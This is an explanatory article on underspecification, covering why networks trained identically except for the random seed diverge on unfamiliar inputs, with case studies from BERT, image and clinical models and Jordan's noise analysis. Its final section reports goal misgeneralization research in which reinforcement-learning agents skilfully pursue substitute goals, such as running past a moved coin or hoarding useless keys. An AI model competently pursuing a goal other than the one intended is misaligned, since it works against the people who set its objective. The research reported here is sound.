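# Underspecification and seed-dependent generalization: why identically trained neural networks diverge on new inputs, and what this means for their moral verdicts

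## What does training leave undecided?

A procedure for training machine-learning systems is underspecified when it could return many different systems that score equally well on data like the training data. For example, two neural networks can be trained with the same procedure and examples, differing only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They can get nearly the same score on a test and then give different answers to unfamiliar kinds of input. Researchers have found this effect in image recognition, language processing, clinical prediction and genomics. It also matters for moral questions, because a trained system can give a verdict on a case that resembles no earlier one and for which nobody has a correct answer to check against.

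### Networks, runs and seeds

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which algorithms adjust the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The usual method is gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves each weight a small step in that direction, and repeats the process. The trained network consists of the final weights and the wiring between the neurons.

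Gradient descent usually starts from a set of random weights. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) explains that a random seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom generator, a routine whose output looks random but is determined by the seed. The generator typically sets the starting weights. It may also determine the order in which small batches of examples are fed to the network, and which units drop out at a given step if the training method switches some off at random. A run is one complete execution of training, from starting weights to finished network.

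Bethard notes that there is no intuitive explanation for why one random seed should work better than another, so practitioners who care about the choice try several. Fixing the seed also does not remove all randomness, since some software libraries have produced different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. Among 85 articles on language processing from 2015 to 2021, Bethard counted 24 that used a single fixed seed. Readers of those articles cannot tell how much the results would have changed with another seed.

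Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, they feed a network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of information. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit it to a task or shape its behavior. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so runs built on the same base model share most of their starting point. The seed still affects the order of the training batches and the initialization of parameters, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). The same paper notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is so expensive. Pretraining costs far more. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so few developers will repeat the process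 just to test another seed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A network with enough weights could do well on its training examples by memorizing them. To check for this, practitioners set aside part of the data before training and score the trained network on it. This held-out test works well for its purpose, which is to measure whether the network makes useful predictions on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* includes that goal in its definition of machine learning. A distribution here means a source of data and a way of sampling from it, which together determine which inputs appear, how often, and with what answers.

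Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and are sampled in the same way. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source or combine features in ways the training data did not. If an eye clinic buys a new type of camera, its classifier receives out-of-distribution inputs even if the patients are the same as before. The distinction is hard to apply strictly because sources rarely stay the same. Google's glossary compares the assumption of an unchanging source to the ideal gas of physics, a useful construct that almost never occurs exactly. A held-out score can still support a claim about average performance on more in-distribution inputs, but it provides very little evidence about anything else.

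*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller than the stars, and each kind of object tends to appear in its own part of the frame. The network could sort the pictures by shape, by counting white pixels, or by location. All three rules classify both the training and held-out pictures correctly, and no number of additional pictures from the same source would distinguish them. The pixel-counting rule would fail on pictures with randomized object sizes.

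### The set F*

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made this situation into a definition. Their unit of analysis is the pipeline, the full procedure that someone follows to train and validate a predictor. A predictor is any function from inputs to outputs, and a trained network is one. Write F for the set of all predictors that the chosen type of model can express, and P for the training distribution. The risk of a predictor f is its average loss over that distribution:

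R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y the right answer, and ℓ the loss for a single prediction. Training searches for an f with low risk, and the held-out test estimates the risk of the resulting f. D'Amour and colleagues use F* for the set of predictors in F whose risk is close to the lowest attainable. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*.

So the term describes the pipeline, not a single trained network. Underspecification can be harmless. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. It becomes a problem when members of F* that are interchangeable on P behave differently outside P.

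Statisticians had long known that many models can fit the same data equally well. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces this idea to the "Rashomon effect" that Leo Breiman described in 2001. D'Amour and colleagues added a comparison of near-equal predictors on inputs outside the training distribution. In their retraining experiments, changing the seed alone was enough to make the predictors differ on those inputs.

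*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plainer account for Google's research blog, describes the problem as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For example, a team building a classifier for skin conditions wants it to work on every skin type, but a pipeline that checks only average accuracy on held-out photographs guarantees only average accuracy. F* may well contain a predictor that meets all the team's requirements, but nothing in the pipeline favors it over the others, and the seed, the order of the data or the hardware can affect which one training produces.

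Neural networks tend to have more weights than training examples, often many more. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), a mathematical survey, notes that infinitely many settings of the weights will then generally fit the data perfectly. It describes the question of which setting the training algorithm selects as central to understanding such networks. This question has an exact answer when there are only two weights.

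### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two input features, x₁ and x₂. In every training example the two features are equal, and the target, or correct answer, equals x₁. For example, the input (1, 1) has target 1, and (−2, −2) has target −2. A model that outputs x₁ fits every example, as does one that outputs x₂ or any mixture of the two whose weights add up to 1.

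On an example where both features equal x, the model outputs (w₁ + w₂)x, and its squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²x². The slope of that error with respect to either weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1)x². Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the slope from each weight, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum changes until it reaches 1, where the slope is zero, but their difference, w₁ − w₂, stays at its initial value.

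Suppose one seed gives the starting weights (0.3, −0.2). On the example (1, 1) the model outputs 0.1 where it should output 1, and both slopes are −1.8. With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.18, to (0.48, −0.02). The next step adds 0.108 to each, giving (0.588, 0.088). The shortfall goes from 0.9 to 0.54 to 0.324, shrinking by 40% each time, and the weights approach (0.75, 0.25). Because both weights change by the same amount at each step, their difference stays at 0.5. A second seed gives (−0.4, 0.6), with a difference of −1, and that run ends at (0, 1).

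| Starting weights | Final weights | Output on (3, 3) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.2) | (0.75, 0.25) | 3 | 0.5 |
| (−0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0 |

All these models would score perfectly on a held-out test of a million new examples with equal features, but their outputs for (1, −1) differ in sign. Both 1 and −1 can appear as feature values in training, but never in this combination.

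For any weights that add up to 1, the output can be split in two:

output = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2

Training determines the first term, which is the same for every run. The second is left over from the random start. It is zero whenever the two features are equal, so no in-distribution test can detect it, and it grows in proportion to the gap between them. At (1, 0.9) the first two models output 0.975 and 0.9, a difference that most people would overlook. At (1, −1) the difference is 1.5. Neither more training nor more data of the same kind shrinks it. Adding the single example (1, −1) with target 1 to the training set would eliminate it, because the weights (1, 0) would then be the only perfect solution, whatever the seed.

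In terms of the definition, F is the plane of weight pairs, and F* is the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 plus a thin band around it containing pairs that nearly satisfy the equation. Each run starts at a random point in the plane and moves straight to the nearest point on the line.

This is true of linear models in general. *Neural Network Approximation* splits the weights into a component that the data can affect and a component that they cannot. Gradient descent never changes the second component, so the final weights are the smallest perfect solution plus the part of the random starting weights that the data cannot affect. In the example, the smallest perfect solution is (0.5, 0.5), and the first seed contributed (0.25, −0.25). *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) derives the equivalent result that gradient descent on a linear model finds the perfect solution closest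 to its starting point.

The result holds only approximately for neural networks, which are not linear. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that, under certain conditions on how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, gradient descent on a nonlinear model still ends near its start, within a fixed multiple of the distance from the start to the closest perfect solution. They apply the theory to shallow networks, among other cases. The survey reports similar results for very wide networks. Neither work shows that a large language model retains its starting weights so clearly, and the two-weight model is better read as proof that starting weights can persist through training than as an estimate of how much they do.

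### When every run fails alike

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another well-known source of poor performance on new inputs, which they call structural mismatch between the training domain and the domain of use. Under mismatch, the predictor that scores best in training must rely on a misleading feature. Their example concerns skin images and surgical ink. If doctors mark the lesions that worry them before photographing them, the ink carries real information about the diagnosis, and a predictor that ignores it will score worse than one that uses it. The held-out photographs bear the same marks, so predictors that use the ink also score better on the test. They can then perform poorly when someone uses them on unmarked skin.

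A small change turns the two-weight model into a case of this kind. Suppose x₂ still equals the target exactly in the training data, but x₁ is now a noisy measurement of it. Any weight on x₁ then adds error, so the line of perfect solutions shrinks to one point, (0, 1), and every run ends there wherever it starts. If x₂ later loses its connection with the target, all the runs make the same errors.

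Retraining with new seeds should therefore produce similar failures under mismatch but different failures under underspecification, where some runs may not fail at all. Under mismatch, removing the flaw also means accepting a lower in-distribution score. Under underspecification, F* may already contain a predictor that lacks the flaw and scores as well as any other, and the difficulty is getting the pipeline to select it.

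If retrained runs diverge, the pipeline has left something open, but if they agree, mismatch is only one possible reason. As the last row of the table shows, starting every run at (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5) every time, so all the runs answer 0 even though the data favored neither feature. A penalty on large weights, a common addition to the loss, would also pull all runs toward nearly the same weights. The agreement here comes from a bias in the training procedure. Under the definition, this pipeline is no longer underspecified, because it can return only one predictor, but the examples are as ambiguous as before.

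Real networks also have such habits. On the stars and moons, where shape, pixel count and location all fit, a standard fully connected network learned to use location, which a person would be unlikely to do. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related bias toward short rules. Suppose a learner sees every string of zeros and ones up to length four, and must accept only those with some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings is correct on every training input and can be shorter than the general rule, so a learner biased toward short rules may learn the list and reject 000111. The paper calls a rule a shortcut if it is simpler than the intended rule and matches it on all the training inputs. Runs that share a bias toward simplicity can all learn the same shortcut.

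### Stress tests

If held-out scores cannot separate the members of F*, we need another kind of evaluation, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stress test. A held-out test measures average performance on more inputs from the training distribution. The designer of a stress test considers which rules a network might have learned, then picks inputs on which those rules give different answers. For the two-weight model, the single input (1, −1) is a complete stress test. *Certifying Interventional Agreement* formalizes this idea and derives the minimal test for deciding between two candidate models.

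D'Amour and colleagues discuss three types of test. The first breaks the score down by subgroup, such as skin type, because a good average can hide bad results for a minority of cases. The second measures performance on a deliberately shifted data set, such as blurred photographs or images from a camera not used in training. The third changes one feature of an individual input that should not matter, such as the gender of a pronoun in a sentence about somebody's job, and checks whether the output changes.

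Variation between seeds also matters when the only question is which of two methods is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for this variation to an existing model of false claims in medical imaging. With the extra variance, a claim that one method outperforms another needs more evidence.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) stress-tested 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket close before it has opened. They built the million training strings so that each satisfied both rules or neither, which meant the two rules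 fit the training data equally well. The stress test used 1,000 strings such as "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kind. On the new strings, most of them fell into distinct groups, one following the counting rule and another the nesting rule, with few compromises such as (0.75, 0.25). Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each of 18 combinations of depth, width and a penalty on large weights, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. Depth and the penalty had the most influence on which rule a network followed, but the seed also affected this among networks with two or three layers.

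The test also revealed a small group of networks that it was not designed to find, which classified the new strings by the first bracket alone. That rule gets half of the invalid training strings wrong, and these networks were nearly perfect on familiar inputs, so they must have used it only out of distribution. Even a careful list of the rules that fit the training data may therefore omit the rule a network applies to new inputs.

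Li and colleagues also had to decide which answers were correct before they could report accuracy on the new strings. They scored by the nesting rule, so a network that counted brackets got close to 0%. The same network would have got close to 100% under the counting rule. The training strings supported both rules equally, so the researchers had to choose between them on other grounds.

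## How far do identically trained networks diverge on new inputs?

Li and colleagues built their bracket strings so that two rules would fit them equally well. Nobody arranges ordinary training data that way, and the early experiments on seeds also used artificial data. In one from 2018, Noah Weber and two co-authors trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All 50 scored above 99% on familiar inputs, but on one set of new inputs their scores ranged from almost 0% to more than 90%. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, asked whether networks trained on natural sentences would vary as much.

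They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It was among the best of its time but is tiny next to current models. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The right answer is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs from many genres of English.

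McCoy, Min and Linzen took one pretrained BERT, put a small classifier on top, and fine-tuned the combination 100 times. Only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples differed between runs. BERT's own weights started at the same values each time, so much less was left to chance than if they had trained each copy from scratch.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. A developer using only this test would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

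### The same words in a different order

The stress test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen designed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to detect a shortcut based on word overlap. A network that uses the shortcut answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This is correct for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but wrong if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

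The shortcut works well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it. Those 261 are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a network could handle these by keeping the shortcut and learning a separate rule for negation.

HANS contains 30 types of sentence pair, with 1,000 examples of each. The overlap shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the types and the wrong answer for the other half. The only possible answers are entailment or not, so random guessing would score 50%. A network that relied on the shortcut would score near 100% on the first half and near 0% on the second, so its results would be easy to distinguish from confusion. The designers also chose nouns and verbs that make sense combined either way round,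 such as a lawyer visiting a doctor or a doctor visiting a lawyer, so common sense about who does what doesn't help.

When McCoy and colleagues tested their 100 copies on HANS, nearly all of the variation was on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on some types of these pairs.

| Type of pair | Example of a hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
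|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |
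| Disjunction | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 0% | 3% | 0% |

A copy that scores 0% on swapped sentences has clearly learned something different about English from one that scores 66%. But even the 66% copy, the best of them, got a third of the swaps wrong, so neither learned to tell subject from object reliably. The seed therefore affected how strongly a copy relied on the shortcut, but every copy still relied on it to some extent.

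The swaps also show the danger of drawing conclusions from a single run. The paper that introduced HANS tested one fine-tuned BERT, which scored 0% on the swaps. A BERT fine-tuned with another seed might have scored above chance, and readers could have formed a much better opinion of BERT's grammar.

On passives and disjunctions, nearly every copy gave the wrong answer nearly every time, so someone who retrained BERT and compared the results would have seen almost perfect agreement. The swaps look like underspecification, but the errors on passives could reflect a mismatch between MNLI and HANS, or a bias that all the copies shared, perhaps from the pretrained weights they started with.

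### Errors that every copy made

The copies also made many of the same mistakes on familiar sentences. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out MNLI pairs. Since each was right about 84% of the time, two copies must have agreed on a wrong label for at least 9% of the pairs.

All 100 copies were correct on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on another 526. Each copy made roughly 1,550 mistakes, so about a third of its mistakes were shared by every other copy. Independent errors could not produce this much overlap. If each copy had missed a random 16% of the pairs, the chance that ten particular copies would all miss a given pair would be about one in 90 million.

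Some of the 526 are probably errors in the answer key. In one, the premise gives a figure for empty hospital beds, and the hypothesis attributes that figure to a report the premise never mentions. MNLI labels this pair as entailment, but the copies were arguably right to reject it. Other pairs require world knowledge or simple counting. None of the copies recognized that a character who nodded had not shaken his head. In another pair, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows a second, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. The word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer there, which suggests that it causes some of the shared errors on familiar sentences too.

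The copies were either all correct or all wrong on 7,052 pairs, and they were all wrong on about one in 13 of these. The true rate of unanimous error is somewhat lower because some of the labels are faulty. The copies split evenly on only eight pairs.

### Image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in networks that classify photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their seeds. The researchers also took BiT, a larger and more accurate model that others had pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times from the same weights.

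One stress test used ImageNet-C, the ImageNet test photographs with corruptions such as pixelation or blur. Another used ObjectNet, photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy of each group of networks and, in brackets, the standard deviation in percentage points, which measures how far a typical run is from the mean.

| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
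|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as much when the brightness changed. BiT, the larger model, was far more accurate on every test. Its runs varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more when the contrast changed. A network's result on one corruption was also a poor guide to its result on another, as D'Amour and Heller point out, so picking the copy that does best on blurred photographs would not necessarily produce one that does well on pixelated ones.

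The ResNet-50 networks were almost equally accurate on ObjectNet, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but networks with equal accuracy can be right about different photographs. On average, two of these networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Part of the increase comes from the choice of objects, since ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes. On ordinary ImageNet photographs from those classes, the networks disagreed about 25% of the time. The rest of the increase, from 25% to 51%, must come from the photographs themselves. For BiT, disagreement rose from about 6% on ImageNet to 25% on ObjectNet.

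Many errors on ObjectNet were nevertheless shared. Two ResNet-50 networks gave the same answer for 49% of the photographs, but each classified only 26% correctly, so they agreed on a wrong answer for at least 23%. On ordinary ImageNet, the same calculation gives a minimum of 8%. Moving to unfamiliar photographs increased both disagreements and shared mistakes.

### Clinics and occupations

D'Amour and colleagues then trained networks that differed only in their seed to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Networks with almost the same AUC on familiar cameras varied more on the new one.

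In a second medical experiment, they trained classifiers of skin conditions and compared the accuracy of different training runs on patients with different skin types. They also examined models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. These records contain physiological signals, such as blood test results, and operational signals, such as when staff order a test. Models with similar overall performance relied on the operational signals to different degrees. If a hospital changes its routines, a model that depends on these signals may become less accurate even if the patients' physiology hasn't changed.

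All 100 copies in the BERT experiment came from the same pretrained network, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining might make the copies vary even more. In their study of gender shortcuts, D'Amour and colleagues did repeat it, pretraining BERT with five different seeds. They then fine-tuned each of the five networks with 20 more seeds, which gave them 100 networks for each task.

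One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and another was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. For a range of occupations, the researchers measured how much each network's output changed with the gender of the person in the sentence. They correlated these changes with the share of women in each occupation. A correlation of 0 would mean the network's treatment of gender was unrelated to employment statistics, and 1 would mean it followed them perfectly.

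The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task and from 0.3 to 0.7 on the similarity task. Earlier work on pronouns had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the design. Networks that shared a pretraining seed tended to resemble one another. Scores on the ordinary tests were only weakly related to the size of the gender effect. The group also repeated the HANS test on networks with different pretraining seeds and again found wide variation.

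### The objection from sampling noise

We should expect scores to vary somewhat between training runs even if the resulting networks are equally good. If 100 students know a subject equally well and guess when they are unsure, their marks on one exam will differ because some guess luckily, but the student with the highest mark is no more likely than the others to do well on the next exam. If the scores of retrained networks vary for the same reason, a wide spread reflects the particular examples in the test more than differences in the networks' quality.

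Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks that differed only in their seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test photographs in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Retraining a network many times and keeping the highest scorer would therefore have improved accuracy on new photographs of the same kind by almost nothing.

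This happens because errors on different photographs are nearly independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, about 21.97% of the networks would have got both right, and 21.83% did.

Jordan used this observation to separate noise from real differences. Let n be the number of items in the test, and let εᵢ be the share of runs that get item i wrong. If errors on different items are independent, the variance of the error rate between runs is

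noise variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Any variance above this amount means that errors come in groups, so that a run which fails on one item is more likely to fail on others. In that case some runs really are worse than others. Jordan proves that the true variance, the one that would remain on an infinitely large test, can be estimated without bias as

true variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − noise variance)

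The estimated true standard deviation for the CIFAR-10 networks was 0.033 points, compared with about 0.15 on the test set. The result depends on training to completion. Networks that Jordan trained for four passes through the data instead of 64 had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize whether two sentences are paraphrases. For the smaller model, BERT-base, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy was 0.80 points, but the estimated true value was 0.21. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, about 93% of the observed variance was noise. For BERT-large, the observed standard deviation was 2.24 points and the estimated true value was 2.08, so about 86% of the variance was real. Some of the larger model's fine-tuning runs went badly, but an ordinary held-out test can catch such runs, so they are a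 different problem from underspecification.

These results undermine many claims about lucky seeds, but they come from tests on inputs similar to the training data. When Jordan applied the same method to 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.071 on a newer set meant to match them. It rose to 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. With that much variation, a group of 50 runs will on average contain two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than one point. Jordan says the reason for the increase is unknown.

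The effect is real but small. The standard deviation was a quarter of a point on sketches, compared with a range of 66 points on swapped sentences, so a shift in the inputs does not always cause large differences in average accuracy between networks. Networks that did better on one set of images also did not reliably do better on another. Among the five sets, only the sketches and another set with many sketch-like images had more than a very weak correlation, and accuracy on one explained just 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other.

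### Which findings survive

Jordan's formula also gives a simple check on the earlier experiments. For a given average accuracy p, independent errors produce the most noise when every item is equally hard, so the standard deviation from noise alone cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/n). The table compares this ceiling with the observed values, all in percentage points.

| Networks and test | Items | Most that noise could produce | Observed |
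|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, subject and object swapped | 1,000 | 1.2 | 17 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, pixelated | 50,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, altered brightness | 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| BiT, altered contrast | 50,000 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

The spread on swapped sentences is about 14 times the ceiling, so the BERT result easily withstands the objection. The result is still narrow, because all 1,000 swapped sentences have the same construction. The test measures very precisely how each copy handles that construction, but it is weaker evidence of how the copies would differ on a varied sample of English, where such sentences are rare.

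The results for pixelation and contrast are just as clearly more than noise. The brightness result is too close to the ceiling to be strong evidence, and the tiny spread on ordinary ImageNet could be entirely noise, as Jordan's analysis would predict.

The objection concerns average accuracy, so the disagreement on ObjectNet has to be assessed separately. Two networks can have the same average accuracy and still give different answers to a particular input. Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks had almost identical true accuracy, yet pairs with different seeds disagreed on about 5% of the test photographs. That disagreement matters to someone who needs an answer about one photograph. But it does not show that the networks follow different general rules. Hard photographs near the boundary between two classes would also produce disagreement, and ObjectNet has many hard photographs.

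The gender results are harder to check in this way because each correlation is calculated from a limited list of occupations. The best reason to think the variation is real is that networks with the same pretraining seed resemble each other. Noise that arose separately in each fine-tuning run would not produce this resemblance. D'Amour and colleagues measured it with a standard statistic that compares variation between groups with variation within them. They used the result only to indicate the size of the effect, because the assumptions of a formal test probably did not hold.

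Sampling noise is a more serious worry for the medical studies, where a stress test may cover far fewer patients than the ordinary test. Scores from a smaller group vary more even if the group is not unusual. D'Amour and colleagues addressed this with permutation tests. For the retinal networks, this means shuffling the labels that record which camera took each image, so that the "new camera" group becomes a random set of images of the same size. Repeating this many times shows how much the runs would vary if the camera made no difference.

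The actual variation on the new camera was 2.47 standard deviations above what shuffling produced. Chance alone would give a result that extreme about 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007). This is good evidence that the seed affected performance there, though it comes from only one unfamiliar camera type.

The evidence on skin types is much weaker. The same kind of test gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03 for the four groups of patients. Only the last is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck. D'Amour and Heller also note that some skin type labels may be wrong, because laypersons trained by dermatologists estimated them from photographs. A real effect could have gone undetected in small groups with imperfect labels, but these data do not establish that the seed changes how well a classifier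 works for patients with a particular skin type.

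## Can the seed change what a system pursues or prefers?

The networks discussed so far classify or score inputs, so their failures are wrong answers. An agent instead takes a series of actions, such as moves in a maze. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, a program gives a numerical reward for success, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In an unfamiliar environment, a trained agent may lose its skills and get stuck in corners, or it may keep its skills and head for the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) calls the second failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

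### Coins, keys and a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, like the two equal features in the two-weight model. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

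The agent might also have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. To check this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

A substitute goal doesn't have to match the intended one perfectly. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports maze experiments in which agents likewise kept their skills while pursuing a substitute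 goal.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for distinguishing an agent that pursues the wrong goal from an incompetent one. They compare the average probability of the agent's path among agents that each pursue some goal with its average probability among policies that pursue none. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low but the first probability is, on average, greater than the second. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for an agent that moved at random after its starting point changed. The test uses only behavior, so "goal" and "preference" here do not imply experience or conscious aims.

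In their last maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in color but not shape, 89% of the time. They report that the behavior in their experiments was consistent across several seeds. The training mazes favored neither color nor shape, so the preference for color looked like a bias that all the runs shared.

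### One hundred agents, one hundred seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in that maze experiment. The program shrank each image before the agent received it, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some agents may have gone to the gem because they could not detect the line.

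They built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with no dead ends and with objects redesigned in pure colors. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds. The agents differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the mazes used in training.

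Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested every agent in the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing a yellow gem and a line of another color. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object sometimes crosses the other by accident. When the researchers made the second object invisible, agents still stepped on it about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of the mazes as a full preference. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

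When agents had to choose between a red line and the yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When the line was green, many agents went for it, while others still went for the gem. Depending on the seed, someone who trained a single agent and tested it with the green line could have concluded either that such agents generalize by shape or that they generalize by color. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer navigate.

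The explanation lies largely in how computers store images. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. Training rewards all three methods equally. The table shows what each grid contains when the background is black.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
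|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Line | Line |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

To an agent that relies on the green grid, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training, so the agent should choose it over the gem. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see the green line and should go for the gem. The colors of the textured backgrounds were unevenly spread across the grids, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is why the red and green lines gave such different results at first.

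To test the explanation, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines now looked much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that the agents used both grids. An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

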